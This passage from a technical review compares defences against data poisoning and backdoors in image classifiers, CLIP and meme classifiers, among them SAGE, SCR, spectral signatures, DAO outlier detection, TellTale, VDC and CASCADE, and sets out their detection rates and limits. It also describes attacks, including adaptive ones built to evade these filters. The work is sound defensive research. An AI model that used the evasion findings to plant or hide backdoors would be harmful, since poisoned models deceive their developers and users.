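It's also unclear whether its assumption would hold for the two-dot trigger. A model trained on clean memes would probably classify a correctly labelled non-hateful meme about as well with the two dots as without them. If so, the model's errors would not distinguish those memes from clean ones. Zeng and colleagues tested only image classifiers and list other kinds of data as future work.

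### Comparing examples with verified poison: SAGE

An inspector careful enough to certify examples as clean will sometimes confirm that an example is poisoned. Most defences that use a reference set ignore these confirmed cases. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) uses them to clean the rest of the dataset.

SAGE first trains an image encoder on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, so that pictures with the same label get similar embeddings. It then compares every unverified picture with a small verified set. For CIFAR-10, this set contained 22 pictures, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. If *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between unverified picture *i* and verified picture *j*, the suspicion score is

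*g*ᵢ = Σ(poisoned *j*) exp(*τ* *s*ᵢⱼ) / Σ(all *j*) exp(*τ* *s*ᵢⱼ)

SAGE learns a number *τ* while training the encoder, which controls how much the closest references dominate the score. It removes a picture if the score is at least 0.5, which means that the two poisoned references together weigh at least as much as the 20 clean ones. If the similarities within each group are equal, SAGE removes the picture only if its similarity to the poisoned references exceeds its similarity to the clean ones by at least ln 10 / *τ* (own arithmetic). Han and colleagues report a *τ* of about 13 in one comparison and about 3.5 in another, for what appear to be the same settings. These values would require differences of 0.18 and 0.65, on a similarity scale from −1 to 1.

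The main experiments used 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, 500 of them poisoned. All the attacks left the labels correct. In three attacks without a trigger, which aim to change the label the classifier gives one chosen test picture, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned pictures on average. It removed between 769 and 995 pictures, about 35% to 51% of them clean. Attack success rates, which had ranged from 15% to 100%, fell to at most 5%. When Han and colleagues used Meta-Sift to discard the 1,000 lowest-ranked pictures, it found at most about 105 of the 500, although its developers designed it to select clean examples, not to find every poisoned one.

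SAGE did less well against backdoors. Cleaning reduced attack success from about 90% or higher to 13% for Narcissus, an attack with an optimised trigger, and to between 27% and 46% for three other attacks. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisoned pictures in an attack without a trigger, but attack success still fell from 30% to 10%.

In one set of experiments, SAGE wrongly removed about 200 clean pictures when its clean references included the same number from every class, and between 1,500 and 2,200 when the references came from random classes.

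Han and colleagues could pick the two verified poisoned pictures because they knew which ones they had poisoned, but a developer would have to find them. At a 1% poison rate and a recognition rate of 14%, an inspector needs to view about 3,400 pictures for a 95% chance of recognising two, which takes 28 hours at 30 seconds each. The inspector would also flag about 300 clean pictures (own arithmetic), so someone would have to examine the flagged pictures more closely to tell which are really poisoned. Han and colleagues envisage forensic experts for this work and agree that quick visual screening would not be enough.

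The SAGE researchers did not test what happens if a poisoned picture enters the clean part of the verified set. They also suggest that an attacker could undermine the method's central assumption by making the poisoned examples less similar to each other. SAGE has processed only images, and they say other kinds of data would need a separate evaluation. A meme version would need an encoder that places memes with the trigger close together, and an encoder trained on subject matter might barely detect a trigger made of two dots.

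### Comparing examples with clean references: SCR

*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses only clean references, but more of them. It also trains a provisional classifier on the suspect data and takes each picture's embedding from that classifier. Because the classifier has probably learned the backdoor, its embeddings can contain traces of the trigger that SAGE's separately trained encoder never learned to represent.

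SCR then scores each example in four steps:

1. It looks for the weighted average of clean references with the same label that comes closest to the example's embedding. Subtracting this average leaves a residual, the part of the embedding that clean examples cannot explain.
2. Within each class, it estimates whether a group of residuals is shifted in a common direction, as a shared trigger might cause.
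3. It compares the strength of this shift across classes and marks a class as suspicious only if its shift is far above the median.
4. In a suspicious class, it measures how far each residual extends in the common direction. It removes examples that extend further than the clean references would be expected to.

SCR uses 30 reference pictures per class by default, which means 300 for CIFAR-10 but 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet, or 6% of its training set (own arithmetic). Yang and colleagues tested it against twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine each on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, including both dirty-label and clean-label attacks. They included only settings in which the attack worked more than 80% of the time without a defence. Average poison recall was above 99.7% on each dataset, and the average false positive rate was between 0.2% and 2%. SCR found 99.9% of the warped pictures on CIFAR-10, while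 trained people caught the warping trigger only 61% of the time on traffic signs. After the models were retrained on the cleaned data, the average attack success rate was below 1%.

SCR removes pictures only from classes it has marked as suspicious, so a low false positive rate across the dataset can mean a large loss of clean pictures in those classes. If SCR marked only one of CIFAR-10's ten classes, an average rate of 1.96% means that it discarded almost a fifth of the clean pictures in that class (own arithmetic). Accuracy on the target class after retraining was 92.95%, compared with 95.26% when the researchers removed exactly the poisoned pictures.

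A more basic problem is that the published SCR procedure would never remove anything if a classifier had only two labels, such as hateful and non-hateful memes (own derivation). SCR scores each class by subtracting the median shift strength from the class's own strength and dividing the result by the median absolute deviation, the typical distance from that median. With two classes, the median lies halfway between their strengths, so both are equally far from it and the deviation equals that distance. The higher class therefore scores at most 1, however strong its shift is, while SCR's default cut-off for a suspicious class is 10. When the researchers skipped this step, the average false positive rate rose to between 47% and 63%, so a developer would need another way to decide whether a class is suspicious.

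Reading the sixty reference memes for such a classifier takes only half an hour. But an inspector who cannot recognise the two-dot trigger has about a 38% chance of including at least one poisoned meme among the 30 "non-hateful" references in the Facebook set (own arithmetic). With that meme as a reference, SCR could treat the trigger in other memes as normal variation, which would make their residuals smaller and the poison harder to find.

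## Experiments with outlier detection in embeddings

Unlike SAGE and SCR, other filters don't need examples that someone has already verified, because they compare each example with the rest of the suspect dataset. Like SCR, most of them take the embeddings from a provisional model, and they remove the examples whose embeddings are outliers.

### Early methods that go label by label

The oldest of these filters were made for ordinary classifiers and process one label at a time. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes a filter that records the output of a network's last hidden layer for every training example, groups these outputs by label, and splits each group into two clusters. Clean labels are also split in two, so the user still has to work out whether either cluster is poisoned. The most reliable way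 was to retrain the model without one cluster and then use the new model to classify the examples in that cluster. If they were poisoned, the new model assigned most of them to the class they really came from.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for a direction instead of a cluster. For each label, their program finds the direction *v* in which the embeddings vary most and gives example *i* the score

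*τ*ᵢ = ( (*R*(*x*ᵢ) − *R̄*) · *v* )²

where *R*(*x*ᵢ) is the example's embedding and *R̄* is the average for its label. It then removes the 1.5*ε* highest-scoring examples from every label, including clean ones. The user has to supply *ε*, an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples.

The direction of greatest variation may have nothing to do with the trigger. SPECTRE, which Hayase and colleagues published in 2021, therefore first estimates how clean examples vary, using statistics that a few poisoned examples cannot distort much. It then rescales the embeddings so that this ordinary variation is equal in all directions, which makes the poison stand out. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) explains that a plain estimate would include the variation caused by the poison, so the rescaling would even that out too.

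All three methods rely on labels because they assume that a poisoned example differs from clean examples with the same label. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, the model recognised real speed-limit signs by their appearance, but it classified stop signs mislabelled as speed limits by their trigger. If the examples weren't sorted by label, differences between ordinary subjects could easily hide this difference. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) still computes its scores separately for each label, but CLIP's training data has no labels to sort by.

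A meme classifier does have labels, and activation clustering did very well in one experiment on text. Chen and colleagues added an invented word to positive film reviews, labelled them negative, and found every poisoned review without flagging a clean one. But 10% of the reviews with the target label were poisoned, compared with about 1.6% of the non-hateful memes in Meme Trojan's Facebook set. Most of the poisoned memes are also correctly labelled, so a retrained model would probably give them the same label and they would pass the retraining check as clean.

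Spectral signatures have also performed poorly when labels are correct. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), researchers specified which label was poisoned and let the method flag 135 of 800 pictures, but in most tests it found none of the 100 poisoned ones. SPECTRE worked on some datasets but not others in *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023). *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) warns that embeddings may not separate when the trigger is a single pixel, but Tran and colleagues included single pixels among their triggers and often removed every poisoned picture.

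### k-distance, SLOF and DAO

In their 2025 study of CLIP, Huang and colleagues used no labels and applied general outlier detectors, most of them older than CLIP. The simplest is the k-distance, written k-dist(*q*), the distance from an example *q* to its *k*-th nearest neighbour in embedding space. They used *k* = 16 by default. An example with a large k-distance has few others near it.

A rare but harmless subject can also have a large k-distance, because all pictures of that subject lie far apart. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) allows for this by comparing an example's k-distance with those of its neighbours:

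SLOFₖ(*q*) = (1/*k*) Σ k-dist(*q*) / k-dist(*o*)

The sum runs over the *k* nearest neighbours *o* of *q*. A score near 1 means the example is about as isolated as its neighbours, and a higher score means it is a local outlier.

Suppose *k* = 3, the example's k-distance is 0.6, and its neighbours' k-distances are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. The three ratios are 2, 2 and 3, so SLOF is their average, 2.33.

Dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO) also considers how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If points are spread evenly along a line, doubling the radius around one of them doubles the number of neighbours, but on a flat surface it quadruples the number. The local intrinsic dimension is 1 on the line and 2 on the surface. DAO estimates this dimension, *d*(*o*), at each neighbour and uses it as an exponent:

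DAOₖ(*q*) = (1/*k*) Σ ( k-dist(*q*) / k-dist(*o*) )^*d*(*o*)

If the local dimension is 2 at all three neighbours in the example, the terms become 4, 4 and 9, and DAO is 5.67. The exponent turns a ratio of distances into an approximate ratio of densities, since a circle with twice the radius covers four times the area. SLOF is the special case in which every local dimension is 1.

*Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection* (Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues, 2024) reports that DAO significantly outperformed SLOF, the original local outlier factor and a nearest-neighbour method in tests on more than 800 synthetic and real datasets. These were general tests of outlier detection, and DAO's advantage did not carry over consistently to poisoned CLIP data.

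### Why rare poison looks isolated

Poisoned pictures lie far from the clean pictures but close to one another, because they share a trigger and the model learns to group them. If a poisoned picture were compared with the entire dataset, its nearest neighbours could all be other poisoned pictures, and it would not look isolated.

Huang and colleagues instead compare each picture with a random batch of examples. If the poison rate is 0.01% and a batch of 1,024 contains one poisoned picture, the probability that it contains no others is 0.9999¹⁰²³, or about 90% (own arithmetic). The poisoned picture's 16th-nearest neighbour is then a distant clean picture, while a clean picture usually has similar pictures nearby. Sampling in batches therefore makes poisoned pictures easier to detect, and it also saves computing time.

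The signal weakens once a batch contains enough poisoned pictures for them to become each other's neighbours. Huang and colleagues tested this with a patch trigger at five poison rates. They ran the detectors on batches of 2,048, and we used that batch size to calculate the second column.

| Poison rate | Other poisoned pictures expected in the batch | AUC, k-distance | AUC, SLOF | AUC, DAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
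| 0.01% | 0.2 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1% | 20 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 102 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| 10% | 205 | 0.954 | 0.630 | 0.649 |
| 10%, with *k* = 256 | 205 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The detectors kept working at higher poisoning rates than the explanation implies. At a rate of 1%, a poisoned picture typically had more than 16 other poisoned pictures in its batch, but detection was still perfect. Presumably the poisoned pictures were still farther from each other than clean pictures were from their neighbours. Raising *k* to 256 restored detection at a rate of 10% because the 256th neighbour was again usually a clean picture.

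The poison rate alone would therefore not rule out using these detectors on Meme Trojan. For each poisoned meme examined from the Facebook set, a batch of 2,048 would contain about 20 others, and a batch of 256 would contain two or three (own arithmetic). A developer could use smaller batches or a larger *k* as a precaution. These experiments do not test whether the embeddings would represent the two dots strongly enough to separate poisoned memes from clean ones.

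Local dimension was unreliable as a suspicion score by itself. Its AUC was 0.993 at a poison rate of 0.01% but 0.003 at 1%, where it ranked almost every poisoned picture as less suspicious than the clean ones.

### Detection results for CLIP

Huang and colleagues poisoned CC3M, of which they could still download 2.3 million pairs, and trained a new CLIP model for each attack. They ran the experiments with two image encoders. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which combines small local features into larger ones, while ViT-B/16 divides a picture into squares and processes them together. They used poison rates between 0.01% and 0.1%, chosen after a rough search for the lowest rate at which each attack worked.

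The paper counts nine attacks, but its detection results cover ten. Seven used one trigger, two used three triggers, and one used no trigger and aimed to change the model's answer for a single picture. The last two columns of the table show attack success for ResNet-50 before filtering and after the researchers removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and retrained the model.

| Attack | AUC, DAO, ResNet-50 | AUC, DAO, ViT-B/16 | AUC, k-distance, ViT-B/16 | Attack success before | Attack success after |
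|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.999 | 0.953 | 0.985 | 100% | 0% |
| Patch, correct captions | 0.971 | 0.708 | 0.692 | 95.0% | 0% |
| Colour filter | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.991 | 78.7% | 9.6% |
| Warping | 0.999 | 0.956 | 0.985 | 83.8% | 0.5% |
| Blended-in picture | 0.999 | 0.845 | 0.997 | 75.9% | 0.6% |
| Wavy stripes | 0.997 | 0.961 | 0.993 | 67.3% | 0.2% |
| Optimised trigger | 0.999 | 0.943 | 0.912 | 98.3% | not tested |
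| Three triggers, one target | 0.997 | 0.966 | 0.955 | 79.5% | 0.6% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 0.988 | 0.868 | 0.783 | 74.7% | 15.0% |
| One chosen picture, no trigger | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.957 | 100% | 0% |

With ResNet-50, DAO scored above 0.97 for every attack, and SLOF and k-distance gave almost the same results. The warped pictures were among the easiest to detect, although trained people often missed them in the traffic-sign study.

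Results on ViT-B/16 were less consistent. For clean-label poison, the three detectors scored between 0.69 and 0.71, not far above chance. This may be partly because the model learned the trigger too weakly for its embeddings to show it, as the attack succeeded only 19% of the time on that encoder. Weak learning can be only part of the explanation, because warping succeeded just 12% of the time and its poisoned pictures were still easy to find. The choice of detector also mattered more. Plain k-distance was the best of the three for five of the ten attacks, and far better than DAO for the blended-in picture.

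Huang and colleagues suggest using ResNet-50 for detection regardless of the final model's encoder, since the defender controls the training. This seems sensible, but their retraining tests used only ResNet-50, so they don't show how well a ViT model trained on the cleaned data would resist these attacks.

Even with a high AUC, a detector can raise many false alarms when poison is this rare. To catch 95% of the pictures with a patch, SLOF on ResNet-50 had to flag 0.25% of the clean ones. In a dataset this size, that is about 5,700 clean pairs for about 220 poisoned ones. For clean-label poison the false positive rate was 11.2%, or about 260,000 clean pairs (my arithmetic). With ViT-B/16 the rate was 79%, which would mean throwing away most of the dataset.

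Clean-label poison was also harder to find in other collections. With ResNet-50, SLOF scored about 0.90 for this attack on CC12M, a larger set of image-caption pairs, and about 0.89 on RedCaps, a set from Reddit. For most other attacks it stayed above 0.97. The difference may arise because a trigger moves a picture's embedding less far from those of similar clean pictures when the picture already matches the target caption. Most of the poisoned memes in Meme Trojan also have correct labels, so the same may be true of them.

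Members of the same team had helped design two earlier filters specifically to find poison, but both did worse. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) treats examples with an unusually low training error as suspicious. It scored between 0.28 and 0.64 on ResNet-50, perhaps because an example's error in CLIP training depends partly on the other pairs in its batch. Cognitive Distillation looks for the smallest part of a picture that produces the same output as the whole. It scored at least 0.95 for nine attacks but 0.49 for clean-label poison. Isolation forest, a general outlier detector from 2008, scored at least 0.94 for all ten attacks.

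These results come from the paper that proposed using local outlier detection on CLIP, and the method did poorly in another team's later comparison.

### Removing the outliers and retraining

A developer who has detection scores must still decide how much data to remove. Huang and colleagues removed 10% in their main test, discarding about 230,000 pairs to get rid of about 230 with the patch (this report's calculation). Removing 1% was enough to stop that attack. For other triggers, they say between 5% and 10% must be removed.

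At 10%, attack success fell below 1% in seven of the nine attacks they retested. The colour filter attack still worked 9.6% of the time, and the three triggers with several targets worked 15% of the time. Adding another objective during retraining reduced both figures to below 1%. The researchers did not report results for that objective on the unfiltered data, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from filtering the data.

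Filtering stopped the clean-label attack even though some poison remained. DAO would have had to flag 11.45% of the clean pairs to catch 95% of this poison. Removing only 10% of the dataset must therefore have left more than 5% of the poisoned pairs, or at least 80 of about 1,600 (own arithmetic).

Removing a tenth of the data changed accuracy on ImageNet by at most one percentage point. But the models were only about 17% accurate, and a stronger model might lose more accuracy. Some of the highest-ranked pictures were useless anyway, and inspecting them led Huang and colleagues to an apparent backdoor in CC3M that nobody had planted.

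Two alternative defences, RoCLIP and SafeCLIP, change how the model trains on the poisoned data. When the attacker targeted a single picture, both left the attack success rate at 100%, while filtering reduced it to zero. RoCLIP also lowered ImageNet accuracy by up to 4.6 percentage points.

### What detection costs

Scoring CC3M took 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 processors, or one GPU-hour. On the same hardware, ABL took 4.1 hours and Cognitive Distillation 11.2 hours. These times exclude training the provisional model on the suspect data, which took 400 GPU-hours for CC12M and about 100 for CC3M. Training the final model on the cleaned CC3M data takes roughly another 100 GPU-hours, so filtering about doubles the GPU time of a single training run (own arithmetic).

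This takes much more computing time than a normal training run but is far less work than human inspection, which would take 25,000 hours for three million pairs. A developer with a few thousand memes would need far less computing time and would usually train several versions of the classifier anyway.

### Attackers who adapt, and triggers in text

Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about SLOF by adding a training penalty for high SLOF scores on poisoned pictures. The penalty did not help the attacker, as the detection AUC rose from 0.999 to 1.000. They argue that to evade detection, poisoned pictures would have to look normal in every possible random batch, which is not feasible. The test gave the attacker control over training, which someone who only poisons data does not have. It did not cover attackers who choose their training examples to avoid detection.

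A more important limitation for meme classifiers is that all the triggers were visual. Huang and colleagues focused on images because most existing triggers are visual and because they consider images easier to poison than text in web-scale datasets. Their program computes a suspicion score for each image's embedding and uses captions only as additional points of comparison. If an attacker put a trigger in the caption and left the image unchanged, the image's embedding would contain no direct trace of it. A developer could also score the text embeddings or a meme classifier's joint embeddings, but the reported AUCs might not apply to either.

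Meme Trojan's dots appear in the picture too, so the published method might detect them. But they are much less conspicuous than the patches and full-picture patterns in these experiments, and almost a third of memes contain dots anyway.

### TellTale: following each example through training

In *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025) present TellTale, a filter that uses the model's loss on each training example instead of embeddings of the pictures or texts themselves. They record this loss after each pass through the data. The loss measures how wrong the model's output is, so it can be computed as easily for text as for pictures. They expect the loss on poisoned examples to change differently during training because the model is learning two tasks at once, the real one and the backdoor.

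The method has four steps:

1. It discards the early part of each loss curve and keeps only the part after the model's performance has levelled off.
2. A small neural network compresses what remains, which reduces noise.
3. A Fourier transform converts the compressed curve into a set of regular waves, described by their strength and timing.
4. A clustering algorithm called DBSCAN groups similar curves. Unlike the algorithm in activation clustering, it does not have to split the data in two, so a clean dataset can remain in one piece.

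TellTale needs neither verified examples nor an estimate of the poison rate. In tests with four dirty-label triggers on CIFAR-10, it caught at least 97.2% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged at most 0.23% of the clean ones. On a clean copy of the dataset, it removed 1.24% of the images.

TellTale also worked against Narcissus, one of the clean-label attacks in the SAGE experiments, at a poison rate of only 0.05%. It found 96% of the poisoned pictures (24 of 25) and wrongly removed 0.61% of the clean ones, or about 300 (own arithmetic).

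The two text experiments resemble Meme Trojan more closely than anything Huang and colleagues tested. The first used film reviews, 3% of which were poisoned with a misspelled word at the end as the trigger. TellTale found 99.42% of the poisoned reviews, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. The second used TREC, a set of 5,500 training questions sorted into six types. The trigger was the word "Do" at the start of a question, which is ordinary enough that an inspector might ignore it, and the poison rate was 1%, as in Meme Trojan. TellTale found 95.44% of the poisoned questions, with a false positive rate of 0.38%. At those rates, it would miss two or three of about 55 poisoned questions and discard about 21 clean ones (own arithmetic).

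Gao and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack. The attacker adds "cover" examples, which have the trigger but keep their correct labels, so that the embeddings of poisoned and clean examples become harder to separate. This attack had already defeated activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE. TellTale still found 95.33% of the poisoned pictures, with a false positive rate of 1.97%. That recall and the 94.65% in one audio test are slightly below the 95.52% minimum that the paper's abstract gives for all its evaluations.

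The method depends heavily on its processing steps. Without the Fourier transform, poison recall fell to 83.3% and the false positive rate rose to 40.1%. With the Fourier transform but without the compression step, the false positive rate rose to 35.3%. A developer with a different kind of model might have to adjust these steps without knowing which examples are poisoned, and so without a way to check the result.

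Gao and colleagues did not retrain models on the cleaned data to measure attack success, so they do not show whether the few poisoned examples TellTale missed could still implant a backdoor. They also did not test inputs that combine pictures and text. CLIP would be a difficult case because the batch effects that may have hampered ABL would also make CLIP's loss curves noisy.

A meme classifier does not have this problem, since each meme has its own label. TellTale also did well in a test closer to how meme classifiers are usually trained, in which an existing model made 30 passes through only 5,000 pictures. It found 99.5% of the poison, although 5% of the pictures were poisoned. It is less clear whether TellTale would find the correctly labelled memes with two dots. The pictures in the Narcissus attack were also correctly labelled, but their loss stayed unusually high throughout training.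 A non-hateful meme that is easy to classify with or without the dots might have an ordinary loss curve.

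## Experiments that check whether image, text and label agree

Some filters check whether the words fit the picture, whereas outlier detectors and TellTale look for unusual embeddings or loss curves. In a dirty-label attack with the target "banana", the caption or label is "banana" but the picture shows something else. A filter can detect this mismatch without any information about the trigger, even if the trigger is invisible. The approach depends on the words being wrong, which they aren't in clean-label poisoning.

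### A threshold on the CLIP score

Yang and colleagues, who paired sheep captions with aeroplane pictures, tested a simple filter of this kind in 2022. It uses an existing CLIP model to remove any image-caption pair whose cosine distance (1 minus the CLIP score) is above a threshold. The distances were around 0.75 for clean pairs and 0.85 for poisoned ones, so they set the threshold at 0.80, a CLIP score of 0.20.

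The filter stopped the attack. A model trained on the filtered data returned an aeroplane in the first five results for 0.8% of sheep captions, compared with 86.4% without the filter. Ordinary searches worked about as well as before.

The test favoured the filter because each caption was a simple sentence describing its picture, and a sheep caption on an aeroplane picture is an obvious mismatch. Yang and colleagues did not report how many clean pairs the filter removed. They suggest that developers choose the threshold by labelling a random sample by hand. But at their poison rate of 0.08%, a developer would need to label about 3,700 pairs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned pair (own arithmetic). Most developers would therefore have to set the threshold without knowing how poisoned pairs score.

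### VDC: asking questions about the picture

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *VDC*, replaced the single similarity score with a series of questions. Their filter, Versatile Data Cleanser, works on labelled pictures in three steps:

1. ChatGPT writes several questions for each label that should have the answer "yes" if the label is correct. For "airplane", one question is whether the object can fly. The program adds two general requests to describe the picture.
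2. InstructBLIP, a language model that accepts pictures, answers all the questions for each picture.
3. The program checks the yes-or-no answers, and ChatGPT judges whether each description refers to the same object as the label. The program removes the picture if fewer than half of the answers fit the label.

The CIFAR-10 experiment used four label questions and two general ones. If an image of a frog is labelled "airplane" and one of the six answers fits, the image scores 0.17 and the program removes it, but it would stay if three answers fit.

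Zhu and colleagues tested VDC against six triggers, including patches, blended-in pictures and warping. They compared it with a plain CLIP score, using the prompt "a photo of" followed by the label and the same cut-off of 0.20. The ranges in the table cover the six triggers.

| Dataset | Poison rate | Poison recall, CLIP score | False positive rate, CLIP score | Poison recall, VDC | False positive rate, VDC |
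|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9% | 28.4–52.0% | 1.98% | 99.84–99.96% | 2.75% |
| 100 ImageNet classes | 9.9% | 70.1–82.3% | 1.84% | 99.90–99.98% | 1.55% |
| Ten dog breeds | 9% | 4.4–12.5% | 3.23% | 97.50–99.31% | 4.12% |

The CLIP score did worst on dog breeds, presumably because a picture of one breed is still a fairly good match for a prompt naming another. VDC could use questions about features that distinguish the breeds.

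VDC checks each picture separately, so its results hardly depended on the trigger or on how many other pictures contained it. At a poison rate of 0.9% on CIFAR-10, it still detected 99.85% of the poisoned pictures. SPECTRE, which uses patterns across the dataset, detected between 8% and 97% of them at a poison rate of 9%, depending on the trigger. Training on data cleaned by VDC reduced average attack success from 98.0% to 1.6% without lowering accuracy.

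All the poisoned pictures in these tests had wrong labels, because the researchers took them only from classes other than the target. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that VDC is unsuitable for detecting clean-label attacks. VDC also cannot distinguish poisoned pictures from accidental labelling errors. When the researchers added such errors to the poisoned data, VDC found 99.4% of the poisoned and mislabelled pictures combined, which is useful to a developer who wants to remove both.

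The paper gives no time or price per picture, but each CIFAR-10 picture requires six answers from InstructBLIP and two checks by ChatGPT, or 400,000 model calls for the 50,000 training pictures. Checking 8,500 memes the same way would take 68,000 calls, or about 19 hours at one second per call with none run in parallel (own arithmetic). CLIP's training data would take more work per example, because the program would have to write new questions for every caption instead of once per label. InstructBLIP and this version of ChatGPT date from 2023, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes.

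Asking a model for the label directly can be much less effective. In *MISF*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used BLIP, another vision-language model, to classify satellite and pet pictures, and flagged every picture whose label differed from BLIP's answer. This caught at least 94% of the wrong labels but also flagged about half of the correctly labelled pictures. The researchers attribute this partly to BLIP's limited accuracy. But the false positive rate was between 49.8% and 50.2% in all eight tests, which is oddly uniform for such different datasets, so the set-up may also have contributed.

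Their own method trains a classifier on generated pictures of each class and a small verified set, then gradually adds examples whose labels match the classifier's confident predictions. In the same tests, the method caught at least 98% of the wrong labels but also flagged 4% to 7% of the correctly labelled pictures.

### CASCADE: comparing a caption with the expected one

Web-scraped image-caption pairs have no labels to check, and many clean captions describe their images poorly. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (August 2026) therefore introduced CASCADE, which compares each caption with one that a captioning network would produce for the image.

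Let *x* be the picture's embedding, *t* the embedding of its actual caption, and *t̂* the text embedding that the network predicts from the picture alone. If κ is cosine similarity, the consistency score is

Δ = | κ(*x*, *t̂*) − κ(*x*, *t*) |

Despite its name, a high score means poor consistency. Suppose a picture of a deer has a similarity of 0.30 with its predicted caption and 0.27 with its real one. Its score is 0.03. If an attacker substitutes a banana caption with a similarity of 0.12, the score rises to 0.18. (These numbers are illustrative.)

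CASCADE then fits three overlapping bell curves to the scores of all pairs. It treats a pair as likely clean if it has more than an 80% probability of belonging to the curve with the lowest average. It treats the 100 pairs with the highest scores as likely poisoned and leaves the rest undecided.

The second stage decides about the remaining pairs by looking only at their captions. It assumes that poisoned captions resemble each other because they all name the same target. Each undecided caption gets a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus its average similarity to the captions in the likely poisoned group. A low score means that the caption resembles the suspected poison. CASCADE also scores each of the *q* captions in that reference group against the others, and calculates a conformal p-value:

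*p* = (1 + number of reference captions with a score at least as high as the tested one) / (1 + *q*)

CASCADE removes an undecided pair unless its caption looks different enough from the suspected poison, meaning that *p* is no higher than a tolerance ε that the user chooses.

Suppose there are nine reference captions with scores of 0.10, 0.12, 0.13, 0.15, 0.16, 0.18, 0.20, 0.22 and 0.30, and ε is 0.1. A caption with a score of 0.17 has four reference scores above it, so *p* = 5/10 = 0.5 and CASCADE removes the pair. A caption with a score of 0.60 has none above it, so *p* = 1/10 = 0.1 and the pair stays. The lowest possible p-value with nine references is 0.1, so an ε below 0.1 would remove every undecided pair. With 100 references, the lowest is about 0.01.

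### CASCADE's results

The main experiments used nine attacks on CC3M with a poison rate of 0.5%, or about 16,500 poisoned pairs (own calculation). The table shows what share of clean pairs each filter would remove if its cut-off were low enough to catch every poisoned pair.

| Attack | False positive rate, CLIP score | False positive rate, DAO | False positive rate, CASCADE | AUC, CLIP score | AUC, CASCADE |
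|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 34.11% | 2.06% | 3.54% | 0.9964 | 0.9999 |
| Blended-in picture | 29.11% | 3.33% | 3.20% | 0.9948 | 0.9999 |
| Wavy stripes | 51.60% | 5.59% | 3.22% | 0.9965 | 0.9999 |
| Warping | 49.01% | 7.32% | 3.63% | 0.9936 | 0.9999 |
| Optimised patch (Trojan) | 32.69% | 5.49% | 4.05% | 0.9967 | 0.9999 |
| Invisible trigger that varies by picture | 55.86% | 8.14% | 3.71% | 0.9953 | 0.9999 |
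| Yang and colleagues' attack | 55.14% | 11.13% | 3.77% | 0.9915 | 0.9999 |
| Clean-label | 40.26% | 18.94% | 11.51% | 0.7864 | 0.9453 |
| BadCLIP, a trigger optimised for CLIP | 64.77% | 8.68% | 15.44% | 0.9010 | 0.9358 |
| Mean | 45.84% | 7.85% | 5.79% | 0.9614 | 0.9867 |

The plain CLIP score has an AUC above 0.99 for seven attacks, yet catching every poisoned pair would require discarding at least 29% of the clean data. Most poisoned pairs are easy to find, but in a few the image matches the caption better than in many clean pairs. CASCADE performs much better overall, but does poorly on the two attacks where the CLIP score also performs worst.

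A developer could not set these cut-offs in practice, because doing so requires knowing which pairs are poisoned. In a separate test of five attacks at the same poison rate, CASCADE found 98.2% to 100% of the poison.

The comparison with DAO needs some caution because the reported figures conflict. A filter that catches all the poison while flagging 2.06% of clean pairs must have an AUC of at least 0.979, but the paper reports 0.953 for DAO against the patch. For the blended-in picture, the AUC must be at least 0.967, but the paper reports 0.845 (both minimums are own derivations). For each attack, at least one reported figure must be wrong or come from a different measurement.

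Training on data cleaned by CASCADE reduced average attack success from 80.37% to 0.12%. ImageNet accuracy was 58.17%, compared with 59.69% after training on clean data. Models that Huang and colleagues trained from scratch on the same collection reached only about 17%, so the CASCADE results presumably come from fine-tuning an existing CLIP model.

With only the first stage, the BadCLIP attack still succeeded 89.27% of the time, which suggests that poisoned pairs had entered the likely clean group. Adding the second stage reduced attack success to 0.26%, which is hard to reconcile with the published algorithm because that stage never re-examines the group. The extra clean pairs might have diluted the poison, but the paper doesn't test this.

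Detection added 12 minutes to training on a machine with four Nvidia 4090 processors. CASCADE uses existing encoders and an existing captioning network, so it avoids the roughly 100 GPU-hours that Huang and colleagues needed for a provisional CC3M model.

Three further attacks, designed with knowledge of how CASCADE works, lowered its AUC to between 0.9385 and 0.9577 and raised its false positive rate at full recall to between 8.76% and 11.38%. After cleaning, these attacks succeeded 8.5% to 11.0% of the time, compared with 79% to 90% without a defence, but still far more often than the attacks in the original tests.

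### What the conformal guarantee requires

CASCADE guarantees that a poisoned pair in the undecided group has at most an ε probability of passing as clean, if the reference pairs are all poisoned and exchangeable with the tested pair. Exchangeable means that shuffling the pairs would not change the probability of any set of scores. Under these conditions, the tested pair is equally likely to have any rank among the 101 scores, so it has at most a 5% chance of ranking in the top 5%.

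The guarantee doesn't cover poisoned pairs that the first stage has already accepted as clean. The 5% is also an average over possible reference groups, although *When Modalities Fail to Tango* calls it a worst case. Even under ideal conditions, about 44% of reference groups of 100 would let through more than 5% of the poison (own arithmetic).

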